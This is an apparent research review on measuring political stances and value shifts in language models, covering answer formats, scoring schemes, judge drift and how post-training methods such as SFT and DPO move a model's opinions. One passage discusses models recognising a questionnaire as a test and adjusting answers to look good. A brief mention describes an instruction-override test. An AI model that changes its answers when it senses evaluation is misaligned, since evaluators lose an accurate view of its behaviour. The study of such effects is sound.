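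Barmettler favors the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but hesitate to approve specific laws. Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large rejected almost everything, voting yes in only three and eight referendums respectively, and they turned down progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. Since left-wing parties more often recommend change, a general tendency to vote no would reduce a model's agreement with them even if its politics stayed the same. However, the contrast between principles and laws is less sharp than the title suggests, because Smartvote also asks about specific measures, such as a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month.

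The scoring changed along with the questions. Reducing four options to two can reverse the order of the parties, although Barmettler argues that it can't. Suppose a model answers "yes", "rather yes" and "rather yes" to three questions. Party A answers "no", "rather yes" and "rather yes", and party B answers "yes", "rather no" and "rather no". By the study's graded formula, the model agrees 67% with A and 83% with B. If every answer counts only as yes or no, it agrees 67% with A and 33% with B. This effect is probably not the main cause of the Swiss result, since another graded formula left the order of the parties almost unchanged for every model.

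The models may also have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 97.9% of the time. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement with the voters after the models' release dates, but few votes were recent enough to test this. He also argues that memorisation couldn't explain the shift towards the centre, but it could if the centre party had usually recommended the winning side. The study therefore shows that a political lean measured with one instrument may not appear on another, but not that the same question gets a different answer on a graded scale and in a binary vote.

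### Why do the results differ?

Each of these comparisons changed more than the scoring. Isolating the effect of scoring would require scoring the same answers in two ways, but these studies collected new answers for each format. Part of the disagreement therefore probably comes from measuring different things. Mistral's bias scores combine whether it names a person with which person it names, and the open format mainly affected whether it named anyone. The premise questions in *Framing the Narrative* measured agreement with a claim in one format and readiness to explain it in the other.

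Research on personality and values reports similar gaps between what models choose on a questionnaire and what they write. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared self-reports with 151 people's ratings of texts the models wrote. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* compared questionnaire profiles with the probabilities models give to five possible replies to real users' queries. The second method is closer to ordinary use, but it measures which of the supplied replies a model favours, not what it would write without them.

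Forcing a model to choose produces some of the answers that are recorded. GPT-3.5 rarely chose an option on the Political Compass Test until Röttger and colleagues required it to, so its unforced replies gave it no position on the compass. Forcing best explains disagreement between formats when a model would otherwise decline to answer. It doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 and Mistral each switched sides on some propositions between two formats that both required a stance.

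Models may also recognise a questionnaire as a test and adjust their answers. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that models' descriptions of themselves show social desirability bias, a preference for answers that make the respondent look good. The same bias is plausible for political questions, because Törnberg and Schimmel found that models usually take the asker for a researcher or pollster. But Mistral's BBQ results are evidence against this explanation, since the model looked worst in multiple choice, the format most like an exam. None of the direct comparisons varied the signs of a test while keeping the format fixed, so they can't show how much this matters.

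The remaining possibility, which some evidence supports, is that the formats pick up a common signal but add different errors to it. In *Framing the Narrative*, political signals moved every model in the expected direction in both formats, though by different amounts. Chatterjee and colleagues found that models usually chose the option that matched the text they had just written. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios and either chose one of three ways to handle emotions or rated each from 1 to 5. Every statistically significant correlation between a character's personality and its preferred strategy had the same direction in both versions. The test measured the preferences of invented characters rather than political opinions, but it shows that a choice and a rating can lead to the same conclusion when the situation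 stays the same.

However, some of the error in each format is systematic, and averaging can't remove it. The 19 and 23 reversals in a single direction on the Political Compass look more like a bias specific to one format, such as a tendency to agree with listed statements, than random error.

### Do choices and ratings share an internal source?

Activity inside the models is further evidence that binary choices and ratings share a common signal. Lu and colleagues found that the internal directions behind the two kinds of answer matched in Qwen2.5-14B, and the same match appeared in seven other models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. At the selected layer, the correlation between the two directions was above 0.70 in all eight models.

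The link is causal as well as statistical. When the researchers used the binary choices to find a direction in the model's activity and pushed the activity along it, the ratings from 0 to 9 moved with it. In Qwen2.5-14B, a statement's position along this direction also predicted the model's choice, with a correlation of 0.89, while no other main component of the activity had a correlation above 0.3. Binary choices and ratings therefore seem to depend largely on one internal judgment, at least in these models.

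The same direction also separated true statements from false ones, such as claims about which of two letters comes first in the alphabet, so that judgment isn't specifically political. Lu and colleagues interpret the direction as a general signal of approval and assent. If a model tends to agree with whatever it reads, this tendency could act through the same signal and affect both formats. A choice and a rating would then agree with each other even if neither was a good measure of the model's stance. A correlation of 0.70 between two directions also doesn't mean that the answers match in 70% of cases, because the model still has to turn the signal into a word or a number, and each format can add its own bias at that step.

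## How can one and the same shift look different under each scheme?

An invented example can isolate the effect of scoring, because we can summarise the same answers in different ways. Suppose a researcher gives a model 20 prompts about a wealth tax, collects five answers to each, and scores the 100 answers from −2 (strongly against) to +2 (strongly in favour). Before training, 10 answers score −1, 60 score 0 and 30 score +1. The mean is 0.20, and the labels are 10% oppose, 60% neutral and 30% support.

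### Four invented shifts

In case A, training makes the supportive answers more emphatic, and all 30 move from +1 to +2. The mean rises to 0.50, but no label changes.

In case B, the model stops giving neutral answers. Half of the 60 move to −1 and half to +1, leaving 40 answers against the tax and 60 in favour. The neutral share falls from 60% to zero, but the mean is still 0.20, so a researcher who reported only the lean would find no change.

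The shift can also be measured as a distance between the two distributions. Total variation is the smallest share of answers that would have to change category to turn one distribution into the other, or ½ Σ|*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ|. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how many steps each answer moves.

| Measure | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in mean, five-point scores | +0.30 | 0 |
| Change in mean, labels coded −1, 0 and +1 | 0 | 0 |
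| Total variation, three labels | 0 | 0.60 |
| Total variation, five-point scores | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Wasserstein distance, three labels | 0 | 0.60 |
| Wasserstein distance, five-point scores | 0.30 | 0.60 |

The two distances match here only because every changed answer moved exactly one step. If the 30 supporters had moved to −2 instead, total variation would still be 0.30, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.90. Dividing the Wasserstein distance by the length of the scale, as OpinionQA does, gives case B a distance of 0.30 on the three labels and 0.15 on the five-point scores for the same answers.

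Case C concerns the texts behind the scores. Suppose the judge calls a text supportive if more than 75% of its content favours the tax, and the 60 neutral texts are all 74% favourable. Training raises them to 76%. All 60 are now labelled supportive, so the share of support rises from 30% to 90%, although the average favourable content of the 100 texts rises by only 1.2 percentage points. A five-point score with the same cutoff is no better, because its mean rises from 0.20 to 0.80.

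Case D uses token probabilities for a prompt with two options, "agree" and "disagree". One stage of training lowers the probability of "agree" from 0.95 to 0.55. A researcher who records only the most likely answer sees no change, because it is still "agree", although the model would now disagree in about 45 of 100 samples instead of 5. On another prompt, the probability of "agree" falls from 0.51 to 0.49. This would change about two samples in 100, but the researcher reports a reversal because the most likely answer is now "disagree".

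### What each summary misses

The cases follow from general rules:

- A category share misses every movement that stays between two cuts. It also misses equal flows in opposite directions, such as ten texts becoming supportive while ten others stop being so.
- A mean misses any set of movements that add up to zero.
- A distance misses movement inside the categories the researcher gives it, as in case A with three labels. It also misses answers that trade places.

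All three summaries miss changes that cancel out across prompts. Suppose the model starts to oppose the tax on two prompts where it used to support it, and starts to support it on the two prompts where it used to oppose it. The pool still holds 10 answers at −1, 60 at 0 and 30 at +1. Only a prompt-by-prompt comparison shows that four of the 20 prompts moved by two points each, an average absolute change of 0.40.

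A distance between two answer distributions has no sign, so it can't show which side gained. It also never falls below zero, so sampling noise looks like change even when the model is the same. Two independent samples of 100 answers from the same 10/60/30 distribution have a total variation distance of about 0.07 on average. Researchers can estimate this baseline by sampling twice from the same version of the model.

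In real data, too, the share above a cutoff can change while the mean stays the same. In *Why We Shouldn't Rely on Passing Rates to Measure Academic Achievement*, Eduwonkette (2008) pointed out that the average score on New York's English test was 661 in both 2007 and 2008, yet the share of proficient students rose from 68% to 71%. Rounding is an unlikely explanation. If scores were roughly normal, a uniform gain large enough to raise the pass rate by three percentage points would also have raised the average score by about three points. More probably, students near the cutoff gained while other students' scores fell. In *The problem with "proficiency"*, Ho (2008) argues that pass rates give a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends in test scores.

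### When steady change looks sudden

A cut also affects when a shift seems to happen. Suppose the 60 texts in case C start at 60% favourable and gain one percentage point at each of 20 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At checkpoint 15 they reach 75% and still count as neutral, but at checkpoint 16 all 60 count as supportive. A graph of the labels would show a sudden jump even though the favourable content rose steadily. With the cut at 70%, the jump would happen at checkpoint 11, and with the cut at 90%, it would not happen at all.

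Real texts differ from one another, so they don't all enter the supportive category at the same checkpoint, which makes the change less abrupt. If their favourable content follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ* and rises by *v* per checkpoint, the supportive share climbs from 10% to 90% in about 2.56*σ*/*v* checkpoints. The change therefore looks more abrupt when a model's answers are more alike. At one point per checkpoint, the climb takes about 5 checkpoints if the standard deviation is 2 points and about 26 if it is 10.

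Researchers had a similar dispute over "emergent abilities", skills that seem to be missing from small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. In an example from Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's (2025) survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of three-digit addition problems right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%.

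Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring created many of these jumps. A model that gets each token right with probability *p* gets all *L* tokens of an answer right with probability about *p*^*L*. As *p* rises evenly from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, accuracy on a five-token answer goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. When they rescored the same outputs from GPT-3 models by counting wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics.

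Researchers have also created a jump on purpose, using networks that compress and rebuild images. The networks improved smoothly with size, but the number of images rebuilt with an error below a chosen cut-off rose suddenly. Something similar happens when a judge turns the content of an essay into a label. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves more generally that a thresholded score can jump however small the steps in the underlying quantity are.

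Later work suggests that models do sometimes change abruptly, which Schaeffer and his co-authors did not deny. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, a Chinese exam (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). Accuracy stayed at chance until the models' average prediction error in pre-training fell below a certain level. The same turning point appeared in the probability of the correct answer, a measure with no built-in threshold.

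Berti and colleagues object to the smooth metric itself. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 may have only one token wrong even though its answer is 7,000 too low. The same objection applies to stance, where a graded score improves on a label only if its gradations track what the researcher wants to measure.

A third explanation is random variation between training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) reset part of a small Qwen model and retrained it 80 times, changing only the random seed. When exam questions made up 10% of the training data, the runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it hadn't learned the multiple-choice format, and the other scored at chance or better. The split remained under a continuous measure (*p* < 0.001). In their experiments with models of different sizes, the chance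 of a successful run generally rose gradually while the most common result jumped. A value shift seen in a single training run could likewise be typical of the method or peculiar to the seed, and more runs are needed to find out which.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all of them. If categorical labels show a sudden shift in a model's values, researchers can check the graded scores for the same answers. A steady rise in those scores suggests that the cutoff between categories produced the jump, but if the scores jump too, the shift needs another explanation.

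Graded scores still lose information. A follow-up paper, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), measured how closely scores on individual exam questions tracked the computing power used in training. On one science exam, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct answer. Rescaling the probabilities to the listed options cut this share to 40%, and taking only the top answer, as in case D, weakened the correlation further.

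Rescaling does less harm when the question is about stance. If the raw probability of "agree" rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and that of "disagree" from 0.20 to 0.30, the rescaled probability of "agree" stays at 0.67. The model has become more likely to use the answer format, but the balance between "agree" and "disagree" is the same.

How fast a shift looks also depends on how speed is defined. Bhatia and colleagues measure "drift time", the fraction of training steps a model needs before the average probability of a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. Using fewer prompts widens that interval, so the model reaches it sooner and the drift looks faster. For example, if the neutral share rises steadily by 40 points over training, the drift time is 0.90 with a margin of ±4 points and 0.70 with a margin of ±12. If the share hardly moves, its peak may only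 reflect noise at one checkpoint, and the drift time then means little.

### One hundred answers or twenty?

Confidence intervals also depend on what the researcher counts as one observation. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another, so the 100 invented answers give less information than 100 answers to different prompts. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *ρ* is their correlation. With five answers per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3, and the 100 answers give about as much information as 33 independent ones.

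In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error from those averages. If the questions come in related groups, the calculation must also account for the groups. For a maths test that asks the same 250 questions in several languages, accounting for the groups made the standard error 1.88 times as large. Sets of paraphrases in opinion research also form related groups.

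Miller also advises researchers who compare two models to take the difference on each question before averaging. In case A, suppose that all five answers to a prompt always get the same score. The rise of 0.30 then has these approximate 95% intervals:

| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| 100 supposedly independent answers, before and after as separate samples | 0.07 to 0.53 |
| 20 prompts, before and after as separate samples | −0.23 to 0.83 |
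| 20 prompts, each compared with itself | 0.09 to 0.51 |

The verdict in the top row is right but rests on a wrong assumption. The calculation in the middle row corrects that assumption but doesn't account for the same prompts appearing twice. The calculation in the bottom row does both, and its interval is the narrowest because training shifted the responses to only the six supportive prompts, all by the same amount.

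Collecting more answers per question reduces the variance of the average score only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, each answer scores 0 or 1, and the chance of a 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Five answers per question instead of one would cut the variance by 53%, but cutting it by more than 67% would require new questions, no matter how many answers each question gets.

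Twenty prompts are too few for these formulas to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups, below which the usual intervals tend to be too narrow. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against intervals based on the normal distribution for fewer than a few hundred data points. Bhatia and colleagues used 50 prompts per topic, which is near the lower of these limits. Researchers can also estimate the interval by resampling, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does, if they draw each prompt together with all its answers.

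### When the judge changes instead of the model

Even a precisely measured difference may come from the measuring instrument. Between 1984 and 1986, reading scores in the US national school assessment seemed to drop steeply. Zwick (1992) traces the drop in part to changes in the test, including the order of its items. Rothman (1988) reported in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* that an expert panel had also blamed the test's design and administration, although one member, Jeanne Chall, insisted that the decline was real.

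An LLM judge can change without notice when a company updates the model behind its service. If the new version gives +2 to texts that used to get +1, a model that has had no further training produces case A. A revised rubric can likewise produce case C. Lowering the cut from 75% to 73% moves 60 texts at 74% from neutral to supportive. Chalkidis made a much larger change to the IssueBench rubric, lowering the cut from 90% to 75%.

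Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had older and newer versions of three judges score the same research proposals. They distinguish three ways in which a judge can change, each with its own remedy:

| What changes | What it would look like in unchanged answers about a tax | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Origin: scores shift together | A growing or shrinking lean | Convert old scores to the new scale |
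| Order: some texts overtake others | Shifts on single prompts, perhaps with the same mean | Score all the texts again |
| Resolution: scores collapse onto one value | A model that always takes the same position | Don't use the new judge |

Qwen 3.6 scored the proposals more leniently than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation, which was mostly a shift in the scale's zero point. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific justification for each, so a researcher who read only the explanations would have noticed nothing wrong. It could still tell good from bad on code reviews. The models were judging the proposals' quality, so the sizes of these changes don't carry over to measuring stance, but the same kinds of failure could occur there.

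Switching to a larger judge does not reliably improve the measurement. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and found a robust improvement only in the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

Researchers who have kept the old texts can separate the effect of training from the effect of changing judges by scoring those texts again with the new judge. Suppose the mean score was 0.20 before training under the old judge and is 0.50 after training under the new one. If the new judge gives the old texts a mean of 0.45, the change of judge accounts for 0.25 of the rise and training for 0.05.

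For continuous monitoring, *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes anchors, a fixed set of human-labelled texts that the current judge rescores at regular intervals. Training can't affect these texts, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. The method recognised a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to 3.5 Flash as a change of judge in all 60 runs, and a stricter scoring prompt in 110 of 120. In the same study, running an ordinary significance test after every new observation raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed. Testing every checkpoint against the starting model carries a similar risk.

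The anchors have to resemble the texts under study. Zhang and Yang built half of their anchor proposals to be clearly sound or clearly flawed. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors, but by only 0.11 on the other proposals, which could be chance. If training also changes a model's style, anchors taken only from the old essays may not reveal a change in how the judge treats the new ones.

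## Do findings about training and values survive a change of scheme?

Few studies have measured the same value shift in two ways. In those that have, the direction of the shift is usually the same both ways, but its size and the ranking of training methods can differ. Of the two studies that trace value shifts through post-training in the most detail, one averages soft labels for free text and the other counts modal answers to survey questions.

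### One model, two training sets

Bhatia and colleagues studied at which stage of post-training a model acquires the stances it expresses. They started from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts about values written by people in 75 countries, and kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics. At each checkpoint, the model answered all 550 questions five times. GPT-4o assigned soft labels to the answers, and the researchers averaged these by topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 cases by hand and agreed with its labels on 92%.

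The main measure, drift magnitude, is the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus its average at the start. A second measure, drift time, is the fraction of the training a shift takes.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on two datasets, WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and ChatGPT, and Alpaca, which contains instructions and answers written by an older OpenAI model. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B by 0.38, with a drift time of only 0.09. Alpaca raised the neutral share by 0.01 and the supportive share by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way, as GPT-4o labelled 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples supportive.

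The second stage was preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The study compared three algorithms. PPO trains a separate reward model on the pairs, then trains the language model to produce answers that earn a high reward. DPO directly raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and SimPO is a simpler variant of DPO. With two widely used datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Bhatia and colleagues report "minimal to no value drift". They attribute this to the data, in which the two answers in a pair usually differ in style and rarely in stance.

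To test that explanation, they built 9,453 pairs of answers, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When the supportive answers were marked as preferred, DPO raised Llama's support for immigration by 0.53 and SimPO raised it by 0.15, while PPO left it unchanged. Preference optimization can therefore change stances considerably if the answers in each pair take opposing stances.

### Neutral answers or refusals?

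The instructions to GPT-4o define a neutral answer as one that takes neither side or "avoids expressing a stance", so the label covers both balanced answers and refusals. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced. They didn't report this split for the trained models' answers. If the added neutral answers had the same mix, refusals would account for about 0.24 of the 0.38 rise and balanced answers for about 0.14.

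The main result would then mostly be about willingness to answer. Training on WildChat would have taught the model to decline questions about immigration more than to weigh the arguments. The starting point is also uncertain, because a model that has only been pre-trained may produce off-topic text, which also counts as neutral.

### Support for what?

GPT-4o judged each answer's stance on the topic rather than on the question, which handles questions worded against the topic. For example, if a model says yes to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", the answer counts as opposing immigration.

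The method works less well when the topic isn't something a person can be for or against. The list includes "elections and politics" and "family and relationship values", and both a traditional and a progressive answer could support family values. The list also includes "racism", and a judge might call an answer that condemns racism supportive, because it backs action on the issue, even though the answer opposes racism.

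The results with the contrasting pairs suggest that such confusion occurred. After DPO training that preferred answers opposing racism, Llama's "oppose" share on that topic rose by 0.15, but its "support" share also rose, by 0.18. Training towards traditional views of the family, which counts as opposition in these pairs, raised "oppose" by 0.20 and "support" by 0.18. On abortion, where the meaning of the labels is clear, the same kind of training raised "oppose" by 0.90 and lowered "support" by 0.05.

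A second judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with GPT-4o on 93.38% of 25,000 answers. This is good evidence that the labels don't depend on one judge, but both judges could misread answers in the same way. The findings on abortion, immigration and climate change are therefore more reliable than those on racism or family values.

### How small is a minimal shift?

The published changes after preference optimization on UltraFeedback are not all small. The last column adds the change in lean, which is the change in support minus the change in opposition:

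| Topic | Algorithm | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | PPO | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| Abortion | DPO | +0.07 | −0.13 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| Abortion | SimPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | PPO | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | DPO | +0.02 | −0.12 | +0.10 | −0.08 |
| Immigration | SimPO | +0.18 | −0.17 | −0.01 | +0.19 |
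| Climate change | PPO | +0.20 | −0.18 | −0.01 | +0.21 |
| Climate change | DPO | +0.01 | −0.10 | +0.10 | −0.09 |
| Climate change | SimPO | +0.27 | −0.24 | −0.03 | +0.30 |

SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27, which is hard to call minimal. The study presents a smaller increase, the 0.15 by which Alpaca raised support for immigration, as evidence that supervised fine-tuning shapes values. SimPO's increase is also unlikely to be noise. A probability can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so with 50 questions the 95% margin for a difference between two independent samples is at most about ±0.20.

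The neutral share fell in all nine rows, so all three algorithms made the model take sides more often. On abortion, DPO moved 0.13 of the probability out of "neutral" but split it almost evenly between the two sides, so the lean barely changed. On immigration and climate change, DPO and SimPO moved the lean in opposite directions. Whether the two algorithms appear to have the same effect or opposite effects on these topics therefore depends on which measure a researcher reports.

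Whether a shift is minimal also depends on how much the measurement varies when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) criticises a series of earlier studies of how models change for not stating the resolution of their measurements. The closest it found to a baseline for this variation was an older comparison of GPT models, in which answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

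Preference optimization could also have changed the intensity of the answers. According to Bhatia and colleagues, the paired answers in standard datasets differ mainly in features such as verbosity, tone and writing style. Training on such pairs could easily add or remove qualifications, but this hardly changes the soft labels when an answer's direction is clear, so the study can't show whether it happened.

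The claim that PPO preserves earlier values holds for the models first trained on WildChat, but not for those first trained on Alpaca. In the Alpaca models, PPO that favored opposing answers reduced support by 0.20 to 0.53 on ten of the 11 topics. The tables give identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen but different drift times, so one model's magnitudes were probably copied from the other's by mistake. The figures contradict the general claim whichever model they belong to.

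### Eleven mixtures of opinion

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, precisely controlled the opinions in the training data. They chose survey questions from OpinionQA on which the majority answers of two groups fall on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs of groups included Democrats and Republicans, people with two different levels of education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. For half the questions, they wrote 25 reworded versions of each to use in training.

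Each of 11 training sets mixed the majority answers of two groups, with the first group's share running from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters went through five training paths, all beginning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Some paths continued with DPO, some with GRPO, and some with both in either order. In GRPO, the model generates several answers to a question (eight in this study) and learns from the reward each one receives. Here the reward depended on whether the answer matched a target answer. Every stage before the last normally used an even mixture of the two groups' answers.

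The researchers recorded each model's modal answer and counted how often it matched each group's majority:

agreement = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

Amplification is how far a model's agreement with a group exceeds that group's share of the training examples. If 70% of the examples came from Democrats and the model sides with Democrats on 80 questions and with Republicans on 20, agreement is 80% and amplification is 10 percentage points.

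On reworded questions from the training data, averaging the published scores over models and groups gives these results:

| Training path | Amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

Agreement can't exceed 1, so the average over these mixtures can't exceed 25 points. On the questions held back from training, the models moved in the direction of the mixture but didn't amplify it, and the average was negative on every path, from −5.0 to −10.3 points.

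### Modal answers and full distributions

Modal answers can make a model look more one-sided than it is. If a model perfectly learns a 70–30 mixture of two groups' answers, it gives the first group's answer a probability of 0.7 on every question. Its modal answer is then always the first group's, so agreement with that group is 1 and amplification is 30 points.

Liu and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with full answer distributions. They measured the Wasserstein distance *d* from the model *M* to each group and defined a second agreement score:

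½ + [*d*(*M*, *g*₂) − *d*(*M*, *g*₁)] / [2*d*(*g*₁, *g*₂)]

The score is 0.5 if the model is equally close to both groups and rises as the model gets closer to the first. Amplification persisted on the trained questions but was lower on all five paths, and it fell most for SFT alone. The researchers warn that the ranking of the paths may change as a result, which is plausible because SFT and SFT followed by DPO were only about one point apart under the first score.

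They conclude that the use of modal answers doesn't cause the amplification. The second score is weaker support for this than it seems, because it can also report amplification in a model that has copied its training mixture. Suppose a question has two options, the training mixture is 70–30, and the model gives the first group's majority answer a probability of exactly 0.7:

| Score | Agreement | Amplification |
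|---|---|---|
| Modal answer | 1.00 | 30 points |
| Full distributions, if 55% of group 1 and 45% of group 2 chose that answer | 1.00 | 30 points |
| Full distributions, if 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2 chose it | 0.83 | 13 points |
| Average probability of group 1's majority answer | 0.70 | 0 points |

The problem arises because the training data contain only majority answers, while the second score compares the model with the groups' full distributions. When both groups are split almost evenly, a model that follows a 70–30 mixture is more one-sided than either group. Liu and colleagues note that the party groups' distributions are similar on many questions. A fairer test would compare the training mixture with the average probability the model gives to the first group's majority answer.

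The study's confidence figures suggest that the choice of scoring scheme matters most for SFT. Liu and colleagues define answer confidence as 1 minus the entropy divided by its maximum, so 0 means an even spread over the options and 1 means complete certainty. After training on an even mixture, confidence was below 0.25 with SFT alone, about 0.7 with SFT then DPO, and over 0.9 with SFT, DPO and then GRPO. On a question with two options, a confidence of 0.9 means one option has a probability of about 99%.

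These models can all have an agreement score near 0.5 but behave differently. The model trained with SFT alone has no strongly favored answer on many questions and might give either group's answer if asked again. The model trained with all three methods almost always repeats its answer, which matches one group on about half the questions and the other group on the rest. Much of the amplification measured for SFT may therefore come from taking the modal answer. The amplification after SFT and DPO is more likely to be real, because those models put most of their probability on the modal answer.

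### Can later training undo a preference?

Liu and colleagues also started from 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and tried to bring each back to 0.5. A second round of SFT always succeeded, with a final mixture between 40% and 60%. DPO preserved more of the earlier preference, so a strongly partisan model needed a clear majority of opposing examples. When GRPO followed DPO, no mixture could restore balance in four of the 11 versions of Llama, five of Qwen and eight of OLMo. These results use only modal answers, so a model that stays on one side may still have become much less certain. The full-distribution analysis doesn't cover this experiment.

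The final score also doesn't show how easily a preference can be overturned. The researchers told models to ignore their instructions and give the opposing group's answer. Some of the models with three training stages had ended up closer to Democrats. Among these, 54% of the relevant answers flipped in models that had been neutral after the first stage, compared with 11% in models that had been closer to Democrats from the start.

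Both studies find that preference optimization can shift values when the training pairs contrast opinions. This finding is more credible because the studies use different tasks, models and scoring. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) adds a case from outside politics, in which OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO. A related reasoning model went through the same stages without developing that preference, but its DPO data ranked the quality of reasoning rather than the assistant's conduct.

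### Direction, certainty and consistency across stages

The OLMo models are useful for this question because their developers release intermediate checkpoints and training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo 3 7B on 239 policy statements at several stages of training. They sampled 30 answers to each of 72 versions of every statement, then averaged the answers into scores from −1 to +1 on eight policy issues. The stances had the same direction at every stage and differed only in magnitude.

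Post-training changed the scores but not the direction of the stances, so a researcher who recorded only direction would conclude that it had no effect. A higher score after post-training may reflect steadier answers more than stronger opinions, because base models often answer inconsistently, which pulls their averages towards zero.

This may help reconcile the result with *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which found a sharp move to the left after instruction tuning. Most of the base models it tested scored near the political centre on its graded scale, which is based on a US election survey. The tuned models scored around −2.75 with the 2022 questions, close to the average of −3.06 for strong Democrats. Their views were also more coherent. If a base model already leans left, steadier answers alone would move its score further left. The two studies tested different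 models, so this explanation is untested.

Ceron and colleagues also compared the models' stances with those in the training documents. The correlation across the eight issues was already 0.91 for the base model and rose to 0.96 after SFT. A correlation can't show how far the stances moved, because it would stay the same if every score doubled. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) found no significant correlation between an earlier OLMo model's views on US Supreme Court cases and the views in its post-training data. This is weak evidence against a link, because the two post-training datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 and 10 of the 32 cases.

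Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, show how much the choice between certainty and consistency can matter. They gave OLMo 3 7B 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as a random popular butterfly. They made each request 30 times directly, then in 30 everyday scenarios, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. A preference counted as concentrated if one answer made up more than 65% of the direct replies, and as deep if that answer also persisted across the scenarios.

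The share of requests with a concentrated preference rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The share with a deep preference rose only from 9.8% to 10.8% after SFT and 12.6% after the final stage. Every stage of post-training added preferences by the first measure, but by the second the model had most of its stable preferences before post-training began. A survey that repeats one wording could find the same apparent growth in a model's opinions, although choosing a butterfly is different from taking a political stance.

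### Training on political text

In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) used DPO to move two models to the left or right. They trained the models on data from English party manifestos, then asked them whether they agreed with policy statements in five languages. The opinions shifted by almost the same amount in all five. Because the training rewarded words of agreement and disagreement, it closely resembled the test, and part of the shift could have been specific to that format. The researchers therefore also checked the new leanings with open-ended questions, a more demanding test.

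An average lean can also move because the mix of categories changes. *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) trained models repeatedly on political tweets written by earlier models. The average lean shifted over the generations, partly because the share of neutral tweets grew. A researcher who saw only the average might think partisan tweets had changed sides.

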